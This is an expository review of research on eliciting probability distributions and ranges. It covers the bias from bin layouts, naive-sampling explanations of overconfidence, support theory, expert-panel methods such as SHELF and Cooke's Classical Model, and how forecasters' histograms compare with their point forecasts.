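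Eyting and Schmidt found a much larger effect in a side experiment in which 45 people used four bins to estimate the number of dots in a display of 225. Moving all the bin edges up by 50 raised the average derived mean by about 40 dots, but part of that increase comes from how the mean is calculated. Someone certain that there were 120 dots would have chosen the bottom bin on both forms, yet her derived mean, calculated from the bin's midpoint, would have been 125 on one form and 175 on the other. The experiment can't separate this from any real influence the bins had on people's answers.

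### Can a better design remove the bias?

One remedy is to center the bins on the respondent's own best guess. *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann, 2024) tested this with 811 people in the United Kingdom in September 2023, when inflation was 6.3%. Some used the fixed bins of the New York Fed's consumer survey, which are centered on zero, and others used bins centered on their guess. The rest stated a minimum and a maximum, such as 0% and 20%, and then made repeated choices, starting with whether inflation was more likely to be between 0% and 10% or between 10% and 20%. If they chose the upper range, the dividing point moved up to 15%, and so on until it was close to their median. The same procedure then found the 25th and 75th percentiles.

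| | Fixed bins | Bins centered on the guess | Repeated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average derived mean | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Average uncertainty of each person | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Correlation between derived mean and stated guess | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Centering removed the pull toward zero, as the mixture formula predicts. If the bins are symmetric around a person's guess, an equal split has its mean at that guess, so the derived mean is pulled toward the guess instead of a number the analyst chose. That makes the high correlation of 0.85 partly automatic, and it defeats the purpose of deriving a mean if the analyst hoped to correct a poor guess. Centering also does little to reduce the spread, because an equal split over wide bins is still wide.

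Asking people to make repeated choices avoids bins. In a second survey, of 4,018 Americans in November 2024, this method took an average of 167 seconds, compared with 183 for fixed bins. Its derived means were again higher (4.0% against 2.8%) and its distributions narrower. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* also reports higher means and narrower distributions than with the New York Fed's bins, using a format in which people state a minimum and maximum and then set the mean and variance with two sliders.

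The higher, narrower answers from the new formats are what we should expect if fixed bins around zero pull answers down and spread them out, but they don't prove that the new formats are right, since nobody knows what the respondents believed. Kieren and colleagues point out that repeated choices have a weakness too. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a mistake carries forward, and people choose more or less at random as the two ranges become equally likely.

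Randomizing the layout is easy, but on its own it only averages the biases of the layouts used. For the invented respondent, averaging the two forms gives a 32% chance of inflation above 6%, close to her belief of 30%. But it gives 44% for the middle range, where she believes 50%, because both forms have the same bias there.

The main benefit of randomizing is that it lets the analyst estimate w and reverse the mixture:

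Corrected probability = (reported probability − w × share of bins) / (1 − w)

For the Bundesbank data, this correction turns both 5.67% and 8.65% into about 3.5%. Zihlmann treats such agreement as evidence for the method, but it is nearly automatic because he chose w to account for the gap between the groups. Better evidence requires comparing the corrected answers with something other than each other.

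That evidence is mixed. In the urn experiment, where the right probability was known, about 80% of answers were at least as close to it after the correction, but the average error did not fall significantly. For the World Cup bets, the correction reduced the absolute gap between probability and outcome by 16.5%. But absolute error rewards overstated confidence, and the correction usually makes probabilities more extreme. Average squared error, a proper score that does not reward overstated confidence, did not improve. The corrected inflation forecasts did better on every measure, though all 2,477 people were predicting the same outcome.

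The formula also applies one average weight to everybody, so a respondent who sincerely gave 0% to the two bins between −2% and 2% would get a corrected probability of −3%. The estimated weights range from 0.13 to 0.64, so an analyst can't borrow one from another survey. The correction is better suited to group averages in a large survey that randomizes its own layouts than to an individual forecast.

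The simplest remedy is to show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise those answers. In the American survey, Kieren and colleagues immediately computed each person's implied median and chance of deflation (falling prices) and asked whether they agreed. Among people who had used bins, 58% accepted the median but only 46% accepted the chance of deflation, and 42% said it should be lower. The bins had produced an average chance of deflation of 17%, compared with 4% for repeated choices. Those objections are consistent with the form's bias toward deflation, since it offered as many bins below zero as above it.

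The survey did not let people revise their answers, but the percentile format that Leemann and colleagues tested did. Revision cut the divergence from the truth from 0.98 to 0.47 for the wide, lopsided distribution, and from 0.07 to 0.04 for the wide, symmetric one. The revised percentile answers for the lopsided distribution were still the least accurate of the five formats, so revision can reduce the error a hard question causes without making it a good question. Nobody appears to have tested whether revision also removes the effect of a bin layout. A researcher could easily do so by giving two groups different bins, showing each person the mean and tail probability derived from her answers, and checking whether the gap between the groups closes.

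## Why would a full distribution help, and which explanations fit the evidence?

Six explanations cover most of what researchers have proposed. They make different predictions about best guesses, ranges and confidence, so experiments on people can help separate them. Two fit the evidence fairly well: people report ranges badly, and forms with bins make ranges wider. None predicts that filling in bins would make people more confident in their best guess.

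### Better reporting of a sound belief

Someone may have a good sense of how a quantity varies and still give a poor estimate of its 90th percentile. If a form with bins only helps her report what she already believes, summaries computed from her answers should be more accurate than ones she states directly, especially for unfamiliar summaries such as percentiles. Her best guess and her confidence in it should stay the same, and a range she states afterward should be as narrow as before.

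The ball experiment fits this explanation, since drawing helped much more with percentiles than with means. So do two of Hu and Simmons's findings, that best guesses did not improve and that people who had just filled in bins still stated narrow ranges. The rise in confidence does not fit, because better reporting gives people no reason to feel surer.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) suggests that people may state narrower ranges than they believe because they want to be informative as well as right. In earlier work, Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them the answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the answer. A forecaster who knows that listeners dislike vague answers may narrow her range to suit them.

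In the 1997 paper, 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 general knowledge questions, and another 44 gave a best guess with a "plus or minus" error. Asking for 95% certainty did not significantly change the width of the ranges. The ranges contained the true answer 43% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second. To reach 95%, the typical person in the first group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide.

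People seem to be partly aware that their ranges are too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) describes a consistent finding from several studies that when people estimate how many of their own ranges contain the truth, their estimate falls between the level they were asked for and their actual hit rate. For example, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth 45% of the time might expect 65%. The gap between 90% and 65% could be read as reporting error, which a better format could remove, and the gap between 65% and 45% as a mistaken belief.

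### A handful of remembered cases

A second explanation puts the error in the belief itself. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, use the example of someone who doesn't know the population of Burma:

1. She recalls that Burma is in Asia, which makes Asian countries her reference class.
2. She recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries.
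3. She treats those few as if they were the whole distribution. If one of the four countries she remembers has between 25 and 60 million people, she gives that range a 25% probability. If someone asks her for a range, she reads it off the same four numbers.

This is the naive sampling model, which the same three psychologists later developed in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). The person recalls her cases without bias and describes them accurately. Her only mistake is forgetting that a small sample differs from the distribution it came from.

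The size of that mistake is easy to derive. Suppose she remembers n cases drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and the unknown value is one more draw. All n + 1 values come from the same source, so the unknown one is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It falls outside the range of the remembered cases only if it is the lowest or the highest of all, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). Therefore:

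Share of the distribution that the range covers, on average = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

If someone remembers four cases, the range from the lowest to the highest has a 3/5, or 60%, chance of containing a new case, even though it contains every case they can think of. For 90% coverage they need nineteen cases, since 18/20 = 0.9. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

If she trims the ends because she was asked for 90% rather than certainty, she does worse. With four cases from an evenly spread distribution, a trimmed range covers about 0.9 × 60% = 54%. This is within the 30% to 60% that McKenzie and colleagues give as the typical hit rate for people's 90% ranges.

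Hansson and colleagues checked the model with a computer simulation of 188 countries. The program picked a country, drew a few others from the same continent, and built a range from their populations, repeating this two million times. When it drew three countries, the "100%" ranges contained the first country's true population half the time, as the formula implies.

Lindskog and colleagues attribute people's use of so few cases to short-term memory, which holds roughly two to six items. Greater experience adds cases to long-term memory, but a person still uses only a handful when making a judgment. They also show that small samples hide the shape of a distribution. Even when the values form two separate clusters, four of them plotted around their own average tend to look like a single peak. This may partly explain why participants in Tran's and Mason's experiments so often missed the clusters.

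Comparing experts with novices can test whether short-term memory limits the sample people draw on. If it does, both groups should have about the same hit rate. Hansson and colleagues assumed in 2003 that experts draw on larger samples and would therefore be better calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges about both the university and the industry, so each group was expert on half of the 40 questions. On questions about percentages, the experts' ranges were narrower and better centered, yet they contained the true value 44% of the time, against 41% for novices. The gap was larger on questions about other quantities, at 43% against 36%. The similar hit rates favor the short-term memory explanation, although Yaniv and Foster's account, in which people trade accuracy for precision,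 can explain them too.

Another finding fits the simple model poorly. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (2025) found that people's answers differed from one another far more than their reported uncertainty implied, after allowing for biases they shared. If everyone recalled four cases from the same class and gave the average as a best guess, we would expect the opposite, with the variance within each person's cases about three times the variance between people's averages. People probably start from different reference classes, and recalling more cases from the wrong class would not help them.

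### What would more remembered cases change?

A form with bins could help if it led people to recall more cases. Entries stay on the screen, so a respondent doesn't have to hold them all in mind while she thinks of others. Recalling nineteen cases instead of four would raise the coverage of her range from 60% to 90%.

Her best guess would improve much less. If the guess is the average of n remembered cases, its expected squared error for one new case is

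Expected squared error = variance × (1 + 1/n)

The 1 represents how much Burma differs from the typical Asian country, which recalling more about other countries can't reduce. Going from four cases to nineteen cuts the typical error (the square root of this figure) by only 8%, which a modest experiment could easily miss. Better recall should therefore produce much better ranges with almost no visible gain in best guesses, and the SPIES experiments show this pattern.

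If filling in bins helped by making people recall more cases, it should also lower their confidence. A few cases tend to lie closer to their own average than new cases will, so someone who remembers only four overestimates the chance that her guess is close. Recalling more cases should reduce that error, but in Hu and Simmons's studies the bins raised confidence. The bins also didn't widen the range people stated next, though this is weaker evidence, because people may go back to relying on a few cases once they leave the form.

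### Judging a range and producing one

The naive sampling model makes the more surprising prediction that asking for a range (interval production) causes severe overconfidence, while asking how likely a given range is to contain the truth (interval evaluation) causes very little.

Suppose one person gives the range spanned by four remembered cases and says he is certain the value lies within it. On average, that range covers 60% of the distribution. If a second person judges the same range by recalling four cases of his own, on average 60% of them fall inside it, so he gives it about the right probability. A share computed from a small sample is imprecise but right on average. Producing a range leads to error because the lowest and highest values in a small sample are, on average, too close together.

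Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Half produced 120 ranges each for the populations of countries, at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. Each of the others judged one producer's ranges without being told the intended level. The judges were significantly less overconfident than the producers, but when they then produced ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident. As judges, they still overestimated how often the ranges contained the true population by about 10 percentage points, although the model predicted almost no error. Hansson and colleagues suggest that both groups tended to recall the same countries. If their samples were identical, the model would predict no advantage for judging ranges over producing them.

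Winman, Hansson and Juslin reported two further experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). Overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability of a given range instead of stating a range themselves. The researchers also used these judgments to construct ranges. As Haran and colleagues describe the method, a respondent judges the probability of one range, then of a narrower or wider one, and continues until her probability matches the level the analyst wants. The resulting ranges showed less overconfidence than directly stated ones, but the improvement did not carry over when people next had to state a range themselves.

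A respondent who fills in a form with bins makes many evaluations, and Haran and colleagues cite this line of research as a reason to expect SPIES to work. But evaluation works because the range doesn't come from the respondent's memory. In SPIES, the analyst chooses the bins beforehand but uses the respondent's probabilities to decide which of them belong in the 90% range. If the respondent remembers four cases and puts 25% in each of four bins, the derived range runs from about the lowest remembered case to the highest. The respondent has still produced a range, and it is wider than a stated one only to the extent that bins are wider than single values.

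Asking for a full distribution should still help when the analyst wants the probability of an event she chose in advance, such as inflation above 4%, because that calculation doesn't involve choosing a range to fit the respondent's sample. The naive sampling model therefore gives more reason to trust tail probabilities at preset thresholds than to trust ranges derived from the distribution.

### Considering other possibilities

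In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff proposed instead that people search mainly for evidence that supports their first answer. In their experiment, as Haran and colleagues describe it, participants chose between two answers to a question and rated their confidence. Those who first had to consider evidence against their choice reported lower confidence.

Soll and Klayman (2004) applied a similar idea to ranges, comparing three formats that Park and Budescu (2015) describe in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. One group stated an 80% range in a single answer. Another answered two separate questions, giving a value they were 90% sure the truth was above and one they were 90% sure it was below. A third group also gave a median. Separate questions reduced overconfidence. In one comparison of this kind, reported in a post co-written by Mandelkern, 80% ranges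 contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them as single answers and 57% of the time when they gave each bound separately.

One explanation for the gain is that each question prompts a new search of memory, but two random searches would not be enough. If the respondent takes the lower bound from one set of four cases and the upper bound from another, on average 1/5 of the distribution lies below the lower bound and 4/5 below the upper bound, so the range still covers about 60%. For separate questions to help, respondents have to recall unusually low cases when asked for a low value and unusually high cases when asked for a high one. This is the directed search that Koriat and colleagues had in mind.

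The evidence for separate bounds is mixed, because asking for them did not raise the hit rate in the first SPIES experiment. SPIES and separate bounds both split the question into parts, so that experiment suggests that splitting alone cannot explain why SPIES did better.

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, describes what may happen when a form lists possibilities separately. It treats a probability as a share of the evidence, or support, that comes to mind:

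Probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternatives)

Describing a possibility in more detail ("unpacking" it) tends to increase the support people give it. Suppose a respondent's support for a high in the 60s or 70s is 6, and her support for "any other temperature" is 2. She gives the 60s and 70s a probability of 6/8 = 75%. If the form lists the other bins separately, she thinks of cold snaps and heat waves, and her combined support for those bins rises to 4. The probability of the 60s and 70s drops to 6/10 = 60%, and her derived range widens. The range can narrow instead if the form divides the middle more finely than the extremes, as in the studies of partition dependence.

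Unpacking can also work without bins. Park and Budescu describe an experiment by Jain and colleagues (2013) in which business students gave 90% ranges for three financial indicators three months ahead. Students who first forecast one and two months ahead gave wider ranges for the third month than students who forecast it directly.

Hu and Simmons found that using bins raised people's confidence in their best guess, as did naming a second-best and third-best guess. If bins helped by making people consider alternatives, confidence should have fallen. Koriat's participants had to think of reasons why they might be wrong, but a person can fill in a bin without thinking of any reason. Support theory could also reconcile some of the results. The question "How likely is your guess to be within 5 points?" groups all the alternatives together again as "not close", so people should return to their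 original confidence, but the theory doesn't explain why their confidence ended up higher than that.

### Making the probabilities add up to 100%

When people judge several competing possibilities one at a time, the probabilities often add up to more than 100%, as support theory predicts. Someone might give five bins 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 160%. If the total has to be 100%, they must lower at least one of them. Shrinking every entry by the same proportion would reduce the first bin from 60% to 37.5%.

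Shrinking every bin's probability by the same proportion leaves the ratios between bins unchanged. The mean, the median and the 90% range are therefore the same as if the analyst had collected the original answers and divided them by 1.6. The constraint can make the probability of a particular outcome more realistic, but it can't improve a best guess, and it widens a range only if people cut the bins they consider most likely by a larger proportion than the rest.

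The best evidence that the constraint helps comes from Hu and Simmons's studies. People's estimates of their chance of being close were more accurate when computed from the probabilities they assigned to bins than when they stated that chance directly. But assigning probabilities to bins differs from answering the separate question in several ways besides the constraint.

In Campbell's studies, dividing 100% between two answers raised confidence. The requirement to total 100% shouldn't have that effect with ten bins, because the favored bin can get less than 50%.

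A cleaner test would give two groups the same bins but require only one group's probabilities to total 100%. If the requirement matters, the other group's probabilities should be too high, even for bins that people consider unlikely. If rescaling that group's answers made its distributions as accurate as those of the first group, analysts could drop the requirement and save respondents the arithmetic.

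### Averaging several guesses from one mind

Groups often estimate better than their members because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the truth is 60. Guesses of 50 and 80 miss by 10 and 20, but their average, 65, misses by only 5. Guesses of 70 and 80 also miss by 10 and 20, but because both are too high, their average misses by 15, the same as the average of their individual errors. Park and Budescu use the term "bracketing" for guesses that fall on both sides of the truth, as the first pair does.

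One person can improve her estimate by averaging two of her own guesses, if the second doesn't just repeat the first. Asking for a distribution might work the same way, because it makes her consider several values, which the analyst then averages.

The gain depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each guess has errors that average zero and have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two guesses have a correlation of ρ. For the average of k guesses:

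Expected squared error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

| Correlation between errors | Reduction in squared error with 2 guesses | With 10 guesses | With unlimited guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |

Averaging several guesses reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. If a person always guesses too high by the same amount, the average will be too high by that amount too.

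Averaging guesses that one person makes in one sitting helps little because their errors are highly correlated. The person remembers her first answer and tends to recall the same cases. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a 2023 model of judgment, each case that comes to mind resembles the one before it. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later, and averaging helped more after the delay. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) found a quicker method. According to Park and Budescu, they told people to assume that their first guess was wrong and to think of new reasons before guessing again. Averaging helped more with these instructions than with the others they tried.

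Filling in bins takes a minute or two and includes no such instruction, so the correlation is probably high and the gain small. Consistent with this, the midpoints of SPIES ranges were not significantly closer to the truth than those of stated ranges, and guesses made after filling in bins were no better than other guesses. Neither result directly tests the mean of the distribution, which is where averaging should help most. Still, an analyst who mainly wants a more accurate best guess has stronger grounds to ask for a second guess, with new reasons, than to ask for a distribution.

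### Wider ranges without better knowledge

The explanation least favorable to the method is Hu and Simmons's objection that people put probability in some bins only because the bins are there, which raises the hit rate without people knowing any more.

Widening a range can by itself make it much more likely to contain the truth. If errors follow a bell curve, doubling the width of ranges that contain the truth 54% of the time would raise that rate to 86%. In the SPIES experiment on presidents, the ranges derived from full distributions were twice as wide as the ranges people stated directly, but the hit rate rose from 54% to only 77%. By this rough calculation, doubling the width of everyone's stated ranges would have worked at least as well.

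However, the bell curve underestimates how much wider the ranges need to be. It implies that ranges with a 43% hit rate must be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95%, but the ranges from Yaniv and Foster's participants had to be 17 times as wide. Real errors include more very large misses than a bell curve predicts, so doubling the width may raise the hit rate by less. The comparison shows only that the SPIES result does not require any improvement in knowledge.

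Stray probability may not be a mistake, either. Someone who remembers four cases should give some probability to bins where she remembers none, because she knows so little. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* assumes that people make a correction of this kind when they turn a few samples into a probability. In its simplest form, the correction adds a small constant a to the count in every bin:

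Probability of a bin = (remembered cases in the bin + a) / (all remembered cases + a × number of bins)

Suppose someone remembers four cases, and we add a = 0.1 to the count in each of ten bins. A bin with one remembered case then gets 1.1/5 = 22%, and an empty bin gets 0.1/5 = 2%. Zihlmann's formula for partition dependence gives the same answers with a weight of 0.2 on an equal split. The pull toward equal probabilities could therefore be a sensible allowance for ignorance that people leave out when they state a range, even though it looks like an effect of the form.

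If the pull toward equal probabilities is an allowance for ignorance, it should weaken as people learn more, whereas a mere reaction to the form should stay about the same. The allowance should shrink because a constant of 0.1 per bin matters less with forty cases than with four. An experimenter could test this by showing people either a few or many examples from the same distribution and varying the bins. Even a sensible allowance depends on how the analyst divides the range, so the analyst still needs to choose bins carefully.

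### How the explanations compare

Poor reporting and the widening effect of bins together explain most of the human results, including why best guesses don't improve. Filling in a form may also lead people to recall more cases, but no experiment has yet counted how many they recall. The rise in confidence needs a different explanation, such as Hu and Simmons's suggestion that people see probability pile up around their guess and take it as confirmation.

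| Explanation | Best guess | Range | Confidence in the guess | Fit with the human results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reporting | Derived mean beats a badly reported one; later guesses unchanged | Derived range more accurate | Unchanged | Good, except for confidence |
| More remembered cases | Slightly better | Much higher hit rate | Lower | Ranges fit, confidence does not |
| Considering other possibilities | Little change | Wider | Lower | Ranges fit, confidence does not |
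| Total of 100% | Unchanged | Unchanged if all entries shrink equally | Lower when computed from the bins | Computed chances fit; nobody has isolated the constraint |
| Averaging within one mind | Better, but only slightly if errors are similar | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Little sign of a gain |
| Probability spread over bins | Little change | Wider, with more hits | Unchanged | Ranges fit, but honest doubt would look similar |

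## What do forecasters and expert panels gain from full distributions?

Expert panels gain most when an analyst combines their answers. Pooling the experts' distributions has given much better predictions than averaging their medians, though a simpler method might achieve part of that gain. Economic forecasters have gained less, because their single-number forecasts have usually been more accurate than the means of their distributions.

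### Two ways to run a panel

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which aims for a distribution that the whole panel can accept:

1. A facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence and some practice questions.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. In another version, the expert places chips in bins.
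3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to everyone.
4. The experts explain their reasons and discuss where they differ.
5. They agree on new answers, which should describe what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a curve to these answers, points out what it implies, such as the chance of an extreme value, and adjusts it until the group accepts it.

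Discussion lets experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but Hanea and Nane warn that dominant or stubborn personalities can sway a group. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed, uses arithmetic instead of agreement:

1. The analyst writes the questions of interest and a set of test questions, often ten or more, from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will.
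2. Each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question, and in some studies the 25th and 75th as well.
3. The analyst uses the test questions to score each expert's accuracy and informativeness.
4. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight. Analysts often give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.
5. For each question of interest, the analyst takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the experts' distributions give to each value.

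Good test questions closely resemble the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. The test questions could ask for the same share in the years 2015 to 2018, if the only source for the answers is an official report due in December.

The accuracy score depends on where the true values fall. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of them should lie below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above that. The analyst measures the mismatch between these shares (p) and the observed ones (s):

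Mismatch = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Statisticians obtain it by multiplying the mismatch by twice the number of questions and looking up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who answered 20 test questions:

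| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Expert A's 90% ranges contained the truth 80% of the time and expert B's did 60% of the time, yet A's score is about 100 times as high. Informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, varies much less, so it matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy. B therefore can't make up for her misses by giving narrow ranges.

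Cooke originally recommended interviewing experts in person, which is expensive. In *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, Cruickshank (2018) expected student volunteers to be more accurate and less overconfident in face-to-face interviews than in an interactive online survey, but found no significant difference where the two could be compared directly.

### Why experts give only a few percentiles

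One reason is workload. A panel may face a dozen or more test questions before it reaches the ones that matter, and drawing a full curve for each would take a long time. The extra detail also wouldn't affect the standard accuracy score, which depends only on which interval contains the true value.

Experts can find it hard to give even three percentiles. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number she can give as her 5th percentile is zero, which implies a 1-in-20 chance that fewer than zero reefs will be diseased. For a count this small, it would be more natural to ask for the probability of zero, one, two and so on.

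When experts give only a few percentiles, the analyst has to invent the rest of the distribution. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. They took studies in which experts had given five percentiles, removed the 25th and 75th, and tried to predict them from the other three. Neither a simple stepped distribution nor a flexible smooth curve predicted them effectively. If a decision depends on the middle of the distribution, the analyst should ask the experts about it directly.

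### How accurate are the panels?

Rongen and colleagues used 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from 49 studies that used the Classical Model. Each estimate consisted of one expert's percentiles for one test question. Only 27% of the experts scored above 0.05 on the standard accuracy test. On four other tests, 17% to 62% did, depending on the test and on the curve fitted to the percentiles. The tests with the highest pass rates are the least sensitive to the tails, where overconfidence shows up. These results show that experts, too, often give ranges that are too narrow.

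On four of the five tests, panels that weighted experts by performance were better calibrated than panels that weighted everyone equally. The exception was a scale-free variant of the CRPS, which rewards underconfidence and does not detect a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test the panels, which favors the performance-weighted panels.

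Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on the same 49 studies. They set the weights using 80% of a study's test questions, graded the panel on the rest, and repeated this for the different ways of splitting the questions. The weighted panels had a better combined score, accuracy (calibration) times informativeness, than the equally weighted panels in 42 of the 49 studies. Their advantage came from giving more concentrated distributions, as their average accuracy score was slightly lower, 0.43 against 0.54.

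The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed only by luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times, which would make little difference if all members were equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Experts therefore seem to differ in skill, although a dozen questions aren't always enough to identify the best one.

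### Pooling distributions helped more than weighting experts

Cooke and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting a single number on 570 of the test questions. The errors below are geometric averages, relative to the simplest method.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 100% |
| Median of the pooled distribution, all experts weighted equally | 68% |
| Median of the pooled distribution, experts weighted by performance | 61% |

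The gains of 46% and 65% reported in the paper come from dividing the larger error by the smaller one. The errors were 32% and 39% smaller. Pooling the distributions accounts for most of the gain, and weighting then reduced the remaining error by about 12%. That 12% may be an overestimate, because the weights were set using the same questions on which the error was measured.

For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to the correct answer, 200.

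A few very high answers can raise an average by any amount, but they have little effect on the median of a pooled distribution. Suppose five experts give medians of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 2,000, which average 540. If their distributions are pooled with equal weight, the last expert contributes only a fifth of the probability, so the pooled median would be about the same if he had said 20,000.

However, an analyst could get much of this protection by taking the median of the five medians, which is 200, without asking anyone about uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues did not include that method in their comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 32% gain requires distributions. Pooling distributions does use some information that the medians lack, because an expert who is very unsure spreads her probability thinly and has less influence on the pool's center.

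Distributions are more clearly necessary if the panel has to produce a range. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a range of about 0 to 11, which reflects their disagreement. Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake".

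None of this shows that asking for a distribution makes an individual expert more accurate. Every expert in the 49 studies gave percentiles, so there was no group giving only a best guess to compare them with. SHELF offers even less evidence, because it has no test questions and the answers to the questions of interest often stay unknown for years.

### When economists give a number and a histogram

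Some economic surveys ask each forecaster for a single number, called a point forecast, and for probabilities over bins, called a histogram. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) found a way to compare the two without assuming how the probability lies within each bin. If a forecaster puts 50% on growth of 2 to 3%, 30% on 3 to 4% and 20% on 4 to 5%, the lowest possible mean puts all the probability at the bottom of each bin:

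0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.7%

The highest possible mean is 3.7%. A point forecast between these limits is consistent with the histogram.

Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, applied this test to 154 rounds of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2019. The table shows how often the point forecast was outside the limits and the median error, in percentage points, of each kind of forecast (the square root of the median squared error).

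| Forecast | Point too low for the histogram | Point too high for the histogram | Error of point forecasts | Error of histogram means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, early in the year before | 4.7% | 18.4% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Growth, early in the same year | 6.5% | 11.6% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Growth, late in the same year | 3.4% | 4.1% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Inflation, early in the year before | 16.0% | 5.2% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
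| Inflation, early in the same year | 20.3% | 3.0% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Inflation, late in the same year | 10.7% | 2.4% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Most point forecasts agreed with the histograms they were paired with. When they didn't, the point forecast was usually more optimistic, with higher growth or lower inflation than the histogram implied. Earlier studies found similar patterns in surveys by the European Central Bank and, especially for growth, the Bank of England.

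In the table, point forecasts were more accurate than estimates computed from probabilities at almost every distance from the target year. The exception was growth forecasts made in the second quarter of the year before. These results suggest that agencies should keep asking for point forecasts, although Engelberg and colleagues concluded that they should ask only for probabilities.

The large gap late in the year probably comes more from the bins than from forecasters' beliefs. By then, a forecaster may be almost certain that inflation will be 2.1%. If she puts 100% in the bin for 2 to 3%, the analyst calculates a mean of 2.5%, which is 0.4 points above her estimate. Even among pairs that passed the consistency test, the median squared error of the late inflation forecasts was about six times as large for histogram means as for point forecasts. Over longer periods, where the width of the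 bins matters less, the two errors were much closer.

### Why do the two forecasts disagree?

Inconsistent answers came from many forecasters and most periods, so a few careless people can't explain them. Clements also reports that earlier research ruled out rounding and the idea that forecasters skew their numbers because errors in one direction hurt them more.

Some of the disagreement about growth may come from treating every point forecast as a mean. In Kröger and Pierrot's experiments, people asked for a best guess mostly gave the mode. If we compare the point forecasts with the histograms' modes instead, the optimism about growth disappears. In forecasts made early in the year before the one being forecast, 6.7% of the points were too high for the mode and 6.2% were too low. Switching to the mode makes less difference for inflation. There, 13.2% of the points were still too low and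 6.4% were too high.

Clements suspected that forecasters update their histograms less often than their point forecasts, because the media report point forecasts and histograms take more work to fill in. If so, histograms that had barely changed since the last survey should have disagreed with the point forecasts more often, but they did not, and the largest revisions tended to go with more disagreement. There was still some sign of a lag, because when a forecaster raised her point forecast for the current year by one percentage point more than her colleagues did, the gap between it and her histogram mean typically widened by 0.25 points for growth and 0.19 for inflation.

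Harder forms may also cause mistakes. After the survey halved the width of its inflation bins in 2014, inconsistent answers became more common, rising from 11% to 21% for forecasts made in the last quarter of the target year. Some of the increase is automatic, because the limits on the mean are only as far apart as the bins are wide, so narrower bins make the test stricter. A point forecast 0.4 points from the center of the limits passes with one-point bins but fails with half-point bins.

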